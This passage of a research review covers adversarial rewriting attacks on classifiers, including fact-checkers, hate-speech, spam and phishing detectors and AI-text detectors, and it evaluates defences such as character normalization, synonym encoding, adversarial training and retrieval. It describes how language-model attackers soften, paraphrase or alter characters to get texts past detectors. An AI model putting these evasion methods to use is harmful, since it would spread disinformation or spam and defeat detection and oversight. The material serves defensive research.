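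The same problem affects the 7.0% figure, because about 9.8% of rewrites lost their label and all of the false claims that passed could have been among them. The evidence is much stronger for two techniques. Obfuscation got 38% of FEVER's false claims past RoBERTa with evidence, and only 6.7% of the sampled obfuscations had lost their label, so at least about 31% should be real evasions. For repetition, which restates part of the claim, the minimum is about 22%. Both minimums are rough because the annotator read only 30 rewrites per technique.

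At least one of the evasions that Leite and colleagues print corrected a wrong verdict. FEVER labels as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, but the evidence printed beside the claim describes the album as her "third major-label record". RoBERTa classified the original claim as false and a version beginning "True fans of American music must recognize" as true.

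### When a false claim becomes vague

Obfuscation succeeds partly by making claims less specific. In one FEVEROUS claim, the eggs of the Malaysian plover are "incubated for 50 days", but the evidence supports about 30. The rewrite changes the period to "approximately one and a half months" and calls the bird "the species".

The new duration is still false. A month and a half is about 45 days, and a generous reader might accept anything from 40 to 50, but not 30. "Several weeks" would have been true. A vaguer claim is true under a wider range of facts, and the label changes once that range includes the actual fact. Until then, the claim misleads readers in much the same way, so changing the duration alone leaves essentially the same false claim.

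Replacing "Malaysian plover" with "the species" does more damage, because a reader who saw only the rewrite couldn't tell which bird it was about and so wouldn't get the original falsehood. The annotator and the verifier could both recover the bird's name from the evidence, so the rewrite keeps its label when someone supplies the right evidence. In a longer post, the surrounding text might name the bird, but Leite and colleagues tested single sentences.

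A missing name also makes the evidence harder to find. With BM25, a search method that matches words, obfuscation reduced the share of needed Wikipedia pages among the top five results by 53 percentage points on FEVER and 56 on FEVEROUS. With Contriever, which compares embeddings, the reductions were 42 and 45 points. Repetition barely affected either search method because it mostly repeats words already in the claim. Leite and colleagues tested search and verification separately, so they didn't measure how often a failed search would let a false claim through.

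### Attacks on complete fact-checking systems

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four complete systems that find their own evidence. One language-model agent rewrites a claim, and another revises the first agent's instructions after each failure. The attacker sees only a verdict of true or false and may query the system up to ten times per claim.

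Each rewrite must meet a similarity floor, pass a check on grammar and readability, and pass a yes-or-no check that its core assertion is unchanged. The last check comes much closer than the similarity floor to testing whether the label still applies. But it is automatic, so its value depends on whether it catches changes as small as "1986" to "1987".

The attack succeeded on 20.0% to 40.3% of claims against modern systems built on language models, and on 97.0% against an older system that looks up evidence by matching words. Word-level and character-level attacks reached at most 3.9% on the modern systems, but they were at a disadvantage because they require probabilities, which the systems didn't reveal. Bethany and colleagues therefore had to run them on substitute classifiers and then test the altered claims on the actual systems.

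A more useful comparison is with the rewriting agent without the feedback loop, which succeeded on 14.6% to 35.9% of claims. Most of the success against the modern systems therefore came from free rewriting, although feedback added 10.2 percentage points against one of them.

These rates cover attacks in both directions, from false to true and from true to false. Leite and colleagues found that success rates in the two directions can differ more than tenfold when the verifier has evidence, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how easily disinformation gets through. Bethany and colleagues also count any wrong verdict on a rewrite as a success, even if the system had misjudged the original claim. If their tests included such claims, a less accurate system would look easier to attack simply because it made more mistakes before the rewriting.

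### Milder hate speech and spam without links

*From Insight to Exploit* presents two attacks that rewrite hateful, toxic, false and spam messages to get past a language model used as a classifier. In the Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), one language model explains the classifier's decision, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. The Static Deceptor (StaDec) omits the explanation and the tailored instructions, so the rewriting model must determine what to change. Both attacks can revise a rewrite up to eight times.

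These are the success rates when the same model served as attacker and classifier:

| Task | DyDec, GPT-4o | StaDec, GPT-4o | DyDec, Llama-3-70B | StaDec, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Fake news (LIAR) | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Spam, another collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |

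These rates look less impressive when one reads the rewrites. The researchers acknowledge that the rewritten hateful and toxic examples "appeared less aggressive" than the originals. The spam rewrites often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. The rewriting model sometimes added a fictional scenario to the fake news, and the similarity checker still scored the result highly. A false statement about a politician may no longer be misinformation if the text presents it as fiction.

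The researchers suggest that the models avoid slang because classifiers react so strongly to it. In their example, the toxicity detector Detoxify gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence telling people not to use a particular insult. Removing an insult while keeping the hostility would be a real evasion, but a rewriter can also remove both, and the researchers don't report how often each happened. The *HateBench* replication has the same gap for its paraphrased posts.

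All of DyDec's successful hate-speech rewrites also evaded a separate detector, whether GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B wrote them. The researchers treat this as evidence that the attack transfers well between classifiers. It could equally mean that many of the posts were no longer hateful, since any accurate detector should label a harmless post as harmless.

For spam, the researchers argue that a real attacker could put the missing links back by hand. That would restore the message's purpose, but also a cue that a spam filter may use. The attacker would have to test the completed message again, and the study doesn't report such a test.

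StaDec succeeded more often than DyDec on spam with Llama-3-70B for a similar reason. Many of its rewrites were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, but the Llama-based similarity checker accepted them. The researchers recommend GPT-4o as the checker. With GPT-4o in every role, StaDec did worse than DyDec on both spam collections.

### Phishing emails

A rewritten phishing email faces a stricter practical test than most harmful text because it must still persuade its reader to click, pay or reveal something. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a research poster from Washington State University, Liu and Stirewalt tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 82,000 phishing and ordinary emails. They either added harmless words such as "meeting" and "report" to phishing emails or had a language model rewrite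 the emails in polished, professional prose.

| Version | Phishing emails detected | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | – |
| Harmless words at the end | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| Harmless words at the start | 95.9% | 3.8% |
| Language-model rewrite | 88.0% | 11.7% |

The rewrite was about three times as effective as adding words at the start, even though the language model had no access to the classifier's internals. Liu and Stirewalt conclude that phishing classifiers rely heavily on telltale words, which would explain why polished prose helps evade them.

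Adding words leaves the whole original email in place, so the emails that got through this way were almost certainly still phishing. Some of the rewritten emails may not have been. Liu and Stirewalt say the rewrites preserved the malicious intent but don't report checking this, and a language model asked for professional prose might soften a demand or drop a link, as happened with the spam messages. The 11.7% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often that rewriter got actual phishing past that classifier. A rewriter with feedback or several attempts could do better, and Liu and Stirewalt list repeated rewriting as future work.

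## Defences matched to the kind of rewriting

The right defence depends on what the rewriter may change. Suppose a function N runs before the classifier and turns every permitted rewrite of a text into the same string:

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in C(x).

If a function converts every allowed rewrite of a text to the same form before classification, the attacker gains nothing from searching through rewrites or from the classifier's feedback. A programmer can write such a function for look-alike characters in an afternoon. For synonyms the function can only be approximate, and nobody has one for unrestricted rewriting.

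### Cleaning up characters

Normalization undoes character edits, such as look-alike letters and invisible zero-width characters, before the classifier processes the text. Creanga and Dinu tested it on their RoBERTa detector. When they replaced 20% of the characters in machine texts with look-alikes (about 60 per text), 41% of the texts evaded detection.

NFKC is a standard Unicode procedure that merges variant forms of a character, such as full-width and ordinary letters. Cleaning the texts with it made no difference, because Unicode treats the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" as separate letters. A lookup table that replaced common look-alikes with their Latin counterparts cut evasion from 41% to 2%.

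Shill and Nandi deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. Together, these steps exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also altered characters that were already in the originals. All nine detectors returned to their original performance with their thresholds unchanged.

Cleaning also protected human writers. It cut the false positive rate of the detector based on average log-probability from 98% to 1% on human texts with zero-width characters. A better detector does not replace cleaning. Fast-DetectGPT distinguished untouched human and machine texts better with the language model Falcon than with the smaller GPT-Neo, but the Falcon version flagged 99.9% of the human texts with zero-width characters, while the GPT-Neo version flagged only 2%.

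Look-alike letter substitutions were harder to reverse. Only 31% of those texts matched the originals exactly after reversal, largely because the table lacked one Cyrillic form of the capital I. Even so, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector.

Using a bigger table to replace lookalike characters can cause more false alarms. Unicode publishes a list of 1,861 characters that resemble plain Latin letters, digits or punctuation, but designed it to spot strings that people might confuse, not to restore what someone typed. When Shill and Nandi used the full list, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more untouched human texts, while the small table caused no such increase. The full list altered 15% of untouched documents, compared with 3% for the small table. For example, it can turn a capital I into a lowercase l.

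Both studies used English text. A table that converts Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would garble a quotation in Russian, so a multilingual service would probably have to apply it only to words that mix alphabets.

Normalization works when each altered character has one sensible original, but it doesn't work on synonyms, because a reader can't tell from the word "movie" whether the author first wrote "film". Shill and Nandi's cleaning left the synonym-substituted texts as far from their originals as before.

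### One code for each group of synonyms

A defender doesn't need to recover the original word if the classifier treats its synonyms as the same word. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, gave each group of synonyms a single code. If "film", "movie" and "picture" all become "film" before classification, swapping one for another doesn't change the classifier's input.

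Their encoder builds the groups from the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler also uses. It goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word that has no code yet, it finds up to ten neighbours within a set distance. The word takes the code of its closest neighbour that already has one, or becomes its own code if none do. Any neighbours still without a code then take the same code as the word. Once the vocabulary is encoded, the classifier trains on the encoded text.

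The synonym groups can't be perfect, because word B may be close in meaning to both A and C even though A and C are far apart. The encoder must then either merge all three, which erases the difference between A and C, or separate B from one of its synonyms, which leaves the attacker a useful swap.

A stronger defence would prove that no combination of swaps changes the verdict. Testing them all is hopeless, since a 20-word sentence with four substitutes per word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. But the list is finite, and the options for one word don't depend on the choices made for the others, so a defender can work out the worst case word by word. For a linear classifier,

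lowest score = b + Σᵢ min { v(s) : s in Sᵢ },

where Sᵢ contains the i-th word and its substitutes, v(s) is the weight of word s, and b covers everything that swaps can't change. That takes 100 lookups. The invented spam filter gave such a guarantee, because no permitted set of synonyms could bring the message's score below 2.0.

Interval bound propagation extends the idea to neural networks. For each number in a word's embedding, it finds the lowest and highest values among the permitted substitutes, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the threshold, no combination of these substitutes can make the classifier wrong.

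The ranges are often much too wide. Suppose a word has two options, whose embeddings (a, b) are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6), and the network computes 2a − b. Both options give exactly 0. But the method only tracks the separate ranges of a (0.1 to 0.3) and b (0.2 to 0.6), so it returns a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

Training a network to keep its ranges narrow reduces its accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the defences on long film reviews, using a CNN (an older kind of neural network) and BERT. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

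| Classifier and defence | Untouched | Greedy search | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, none | 88.7 | 13.3 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| CNN, trained on altered texts | 89.1 | 16.9 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| CNN, interval bounds | 78.6 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| CNN, synonym encoding | 86.8 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| BERT, none | 92.3 | 24.5 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| BERT, trained on altered texts | 92.5 | 34.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
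| BERT, synonym encoding | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

Adding altered texts to the training data barely helped the CNN, probably because no practical number of examples covers so many combinations. Interval bounds lowered its accuracy on untouched reviews by ten percentage points, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the method on BERT because it doesn't scale to such models. Synonym encoding lowered accuracy by only two or three points, but the evidence for it is that three attacks failed, which is weaker than a proof. All the attacks and defences also took their synonyms from the same embeddings.

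A real attacker chooses their own list of substitute words. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that all but one of the certified defences they reviewed assume the defender knows this list. TextFooler considers 50 candidates per word, five times as many as the encoder, and BERT-Attack's candidates depend on the sentence, so no fixed list contains them.

The exception, RanMASK, classifies many copies of a text, each with different words hidden, and takes a vote. Its guarantee covers any replacement words, provided the attacker changes only a limited number. When Li and colleagues gave no defence access to the attacker's synonyms, a method with no guarantee outperformed even RanMASK, with 13.6% higher accuracy under attack by TextFooler. This method trains the classifier on word embeddings shifted in the most damaging direction.

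These guarantees don't hold when the attacker can restructure sentences, because they cover only texts that keep the same word positions and change the words in them. "Save your money and stay at home tonight" is not a version of "The film was dull and far too long" in that sense, so the calculated minimum doesn't apply to it. In the spam example, a free rewrite got past the filter even though no set of synonyms could. Wang and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover rephrased sentences.

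Giving each group of paraphrases a single code wouldn't solve this. "The council hopes to reopen the bridge" might be reworded as "plans to reopen" and then "will reopen". Many readers would accept each rewording as a paraphrase of the one before, but the first sentence can be true when the last is false. Giving all three the same code would merge claims that a content classifier needs to distinguish.

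### Training against a paraphraser

The next option is to train the detector on free rewrites. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, did this by training two language models against each other. They took 160,000 human documents and had a third model continue the opening of each one. A paraphraser rewrites these machine texts, and its reward is D(x′), the detector's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is human. The detector then learns from human texts h, machine texts m and rewritten machine texts p by minimising

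−E[log D(h)] − λ E[log(1 − D(m))] − λ E[log(1 − D(p))].

Setting λ to 0.5 gives the two kinds of machine text combined the same weight as the human text. Training alternates between the paraphraser and the detector until the detector stops improving on separate validation texts.

The table gives AUROC averaged over text from eight language models on four collections. GPT-3.5 played no part in RADAR's training.

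| Detector | Untouched | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Average log-rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR did slightly worse than several older methods on untouched text, but its performance hardly changed when a new paraphraser rewrote that text. Hu and colleagues report a 31.64% improvement (0.206 in AUROC) over the best alternative, the entropy measure. That measure did worse than chance on untouched text, so nobody would have chosen it in practice.

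Later tests make RADAR look less secure. It missed most of RAID's unaltered machine texts at a strict threshold. DEPO trained a new rewriter against the finished detector and got 95% of RAID texts past it. RADAR's own paraphraser was trained against a detector that kept changing, while a real attacker can study the final version for as long as they like. A fair test of this kind of defence therefore trains a new attacker after the detector's training has ended.

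### Searching a record of earlier output

Krishna and colleagues, who built DIPPER, also proposed a defence that doesn't depend on style. The company that runs a language model stores all of the model's output. To check a suspicious text, it searches the store and flags the text if any output is similar enough in meaning.

Retrieval detects a rewrite by the meaning it shares with the original, so it should work better the closer the rewrite must stay to that meaning. A student who wants a paraphrased essay to make the same argument, for example, has to preserve its meaning. Retrieval helps much less against someone who only needs to keep the text's label, such as a spammer who can advertise the same product with an entirely different story.

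*Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* points out that the defender needs access to all of a model's output. That rules out models that people run on their own computers, and the requirement is even harder to meet when a text could come from any of several companies.

False matches also become more likely as the store grows. Suppose an unrelated stored text has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the similarity threshold. With 100 million stored texts, and treating the comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁸), or about 10%. A company would have to keep raising the threshold as its store grew, and would then miss more heavy paraphrases. Exam answers are a problem at any threshold, because two correct answers to the same question ought to mean the same thing.

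### Undoing a paraphrase, or adding another

A defender without such a record can try to reconstruct the original. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* trains a language model on pairs of texts to turn a paraphrase back into its source. The defence first decides whether a text is a paraphrase. If so, the model writes 100 possible originals, and the defence keeps the one whose style is furthest from the paraphrase's. An ordinary detector then scores that version.

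The reconstruction is rough. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, with a maximum of 1. Paraphrases of machine-written Reddit comments had a BLEU score of 0.17 against the originals, and a single inversion raised it to 0.34. For human comments, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, since people's wording is harder to predict. But the defence only needs to bring back enough of the generator's habits for the detector to recognise. This is how AUROC changed for four of the seven detectors tested:

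| Detector | Reddit | Scientific abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
| RADAR | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.56 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.83 |

The paper's headline gain of 22% is relative. Average AUROC across all seven detectors and three collections rose from about 0.70 to 0.82, which is still a large improvement. The defence also worked when the researchers trained it on film reviews and tested it on scientific abstracts, so the patterns it learns to undo aren't specific to one kind of writing.

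The inversion defence depends on knowing when to invert a text. A simpler test for paraphrases, which measures how much the inversion model would change a text, made so many mistakes on scientific abstracts that six of the seven detectors did worse than with no defence.

The evaluation included human texts, paraphrased human texts and paraphrased machine texts, but no unparaphrased machine texts, so it can't show what happens when the defence mistakes ordinary machine output for a paraphrase and "restores" it. Paraphrased human text, such as a student's own essay polished with a language model, counted as human in this evaluation but as machine text in Hu and colleagues' tests of RADAR.

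Shill and Nandi tried a similar-sounding defence, but it made detection worse. They reasoned that an attacker can tailor a document to a detector but can't control what another paraphraser will do to it. So they paraphrased each text five times and scored the paraphrases instead of the original. With Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on 100 human and 100 machine texts. When the machine texts had already been through a paraphrase attack, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77.

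Detection worsened because paraphrasing narrowed the gap between the average scores of machine and human texts from 4.80 to 1.18. Machine texts dropped from 4.56 to −0.50 and human texts from −0.24 to −1.68. Both kinds of text had taken on the paraphraser's wording. The sample was small and evidently easier than RAID as a whole, where Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.85, but the drop in detection is too large to be explained by chance.

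Shill and Nandi present this as the opposite of the inversion result, but both results can be right because the methods differ. Inversion uses a model trained to move a text back towards its source. It rewrites only suspected paraphrases and keeps the candidate that least resembles a paraphrase. Shill and Nandi moved every text, including untouched human ones, one step further from its source. Together, the results suggest that a rewriting step helps a detector only if the rewriting model is trained to recover what the attack removed.

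### Combining word statistics with meaning

Most detectors that measure predictability average it over the whole text, so they can miss a short machine-written passage among human sentences. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes NeuroStat, a detector that keeps the probability of every token in order. One part detects local patterns in that sequence and amplifies them according to two averages over the whole text, the language model's uncertainty and the rank of each token among its predictions. A second part uses the same model's internal representation of the text, which reflects style and content.

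The two parts could easily learn the same thing, so training penalises overlap between their outputs. This penalty lowered the average squared cosine similarity between the outputs from 0.358 to 0.018.

Li and colleagues trained two versions on only 500 pairs of human and machine-polished texts. They tested both on MOSAIC, their own collection of 16,000 pairs, with machine texts from six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. MOSAIC includes 36 kinds of attack. The table gives AUROC for some of these attacks, and its last row gives the detection rate at 5% false positives over the whole collection. DetectAnyLLM was the best earlier detector.

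| Attack | Binoculars | DetectAnyLLM | NeuroStat, 0.5B | NeuroStat, 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synonym swaps | 0.347 | 0.812 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrasing and polishing | 0.472 | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.681 |
| Chains of translation | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.773 | 0.665 |
| Altered characters | 0.406 | 0.527 | 0.712 | 0.724 |
| All attacks | 0.486 | 0.771 | 0.834 | 0.781 |
| Detection rate, all attacks | 4.4% | 40.5% | 57.7% | 58.1% |

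The smaller version of NeuroStat narrowly beat DetectAnyLLM on paraphrases, but the larger version lost to it, so combining the two kinds of evidence did not reliably help with paraphrased text. NeuroStat's clearest lead was on text with altered characters, where it scored about 0.72. Cleaning the text first would probably have worked better, because it reversed such changes so completely in Shill and Nandi's tests.

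Li and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a dilemma because changing either the meaning or the probabilities disturbs the other. That is plausible for attacks designed without NeuroStat in mind, and their 36 attacks are fixed prompts. A rewriter could be trained against NeuroStat's combined score to lower both kinds of evidence together, as StealthRL was against two detectors. Until someone tries that, the results show resistance only to unguided rewriting.

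### How much evidence rewriting can remove

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, which introduced recursive paraphrasing, also limits how well any detector that reads only the text can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

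A detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV, and it can't exceed 1 either. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. Under the best possible curve, the sloping part contributes (1 − TV²)/2 and the flat part contributes TV, so

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If rewriting lowers TV to 0.2, the ceiling falls to 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At that TV, a detector limited to 1% false positives can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

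Hu and colleagues describe a reply by Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), who proved that reliable detection remains possible unless human and machine text have exactly the same distribution. Longer or repeated samples raise TV because small differences add up. Suppose a detector can use only one cue, which appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts, so TV is 0.2. If the detector has 25 independent texts from each writer and flags those with the cue in at least 13, it catches 85% of machine writers and wrongly flags 15% of human ones. TV for the batch of 25 is about 0.69, which raises the ceiling from 0.68 to 0.95.

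The bound and the reply are compatible, because the bound limits what a given amount of text can reveal, while the reply is about what more text adds. The reply only helps in practice if more text is available. A teacher with one essay can't collect 25, and the sentences within an essay aren't independent samples. Extra documents exposed the author-imitating paraphraser described earlier when it rewrote blog text, but not when it rewrote Reddit text.

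Total variation also explains the limits of rewriting as a defence. Putting human and machine texts through the same program can never increase total variation, because a detector could run that program itself as its first step. So neither paraphrasing before scoring nor paraphrase inversion can raise the best accuracy that any detector could reach. Inversion can still help, because real detectors fall well short of that limit and the inversion model has learned from its training data what paraphrasers do to a text.

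### Signals outside the text

The ceiling doesn't apply to evidence that isn't in the text. Retrieval uses a provider's records, fact-checkers use outside evidence, and a social platform has data on how each account behaves.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared an account classifier with a content classifier on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The account classifier used 24 facts about the account, such as its age, how many accounts it followed and whether its profile was complete. The content classifier used 12 simple measurements of the profile description and one post, such as length and the number of links. On accounts held back for testing, the account classifier had an AUROC of 0.981 and the content classifier had 0.842.

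Katyal then simulated rewriting in two ways. In the milder version, a program edited the bots' posts to match human use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters, and the content classifier's score fell to 0.785. In the harsher version, he replaced the content measurements themselves with values drawn from human accounts, and the score fell to 0.466. The account classifier stayed at 0.981 both times, and a classifier that used both content and account information fell only from 0.984 to 0.978 in the harsher test.

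With 730 test accounts, 0.466 is within about one and a half standard errors of 0.5, although Katyal describes it as well below chance. A result near 0.5 is expected when all the evidence has been replaced with human values. The steady 0.981 was equally predictable, because none of the 24 facts depends on what a post contains. The study mainly shows how well account history works by itself.

Even that needs some caution, because the data come from 2017 and 2018, when 46% of the human accounts in the sample had a verified badge and only 1% of the bots did. Twitter has since begun selling verification. Bot operators can also buy old accounts, which Katyal acknowledges but didn't simulate. The tests used no language model, and a classifier that read whole posts would have been a stronger baseline than one that used 12 simple measurements.

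Checking account history also can't replace a classifier that judges what a post says. The check can identify a bot whose posts are harmless and miss a person who posts hate speech from a ten-year-old account.

### What a robustness test should report

A claim that a classifier resists rewriting means little unless it states the limits on the rewriting. Li and colleagues set four limits for every attack in their 2021 comparison of defences. Sentence similarity had to be at least 0.84, and each word had at most 50 candidate replacements. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in news items, which averaged 44 words, and 10% in film reviews, which averaged 208, because some attacks would otherwise replace every word. The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

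A study should also check that its rewrites stayed within the limits. TextFooler's code applied a looser threshold than its paper described, and DEPO's rewrites met the minimum similarity only on average. Reporting the share of individual rewrites that passed every rule would have revealed both problems.

A report on a defence should be just as precise about the feedback the attacker received and the number of tries allowed. Li and colleagues' query limit allows about 2,200 queries for a typical news item and 10,400 for a typical review. A classifier that fails under those conditions might hold up on a platform that accepts 50 posts a day, so success rates at several query limits are more useful than a rate at only one. The report should also state whether the attacker trained or searched against the complete defence, including any cleaning step, or against an earlier version without that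 step.

For content classifiers, researchers should report what share of the successful rewrites kept their label in readers' judgment, and how many rewrites those readers checked. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If 27 of 30 rewrites keep their label, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. For AI-text detectors, researchers have to state how they label human text that a machine has paraphrased.

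The last requirement is to edit human texts in the same way and report how many the classifier flags at its unchanged threshold. Shill and Nandi recommend doing this for every attack and stating whether the texts were cleaned first. They also recommend reporting results separately by text length and by generator. In their tests, the choice of generator changed Binoculars' AUROC about three times as much as the worst attack did, and testing only chat models would have missed Binoculars' weakness on older models.
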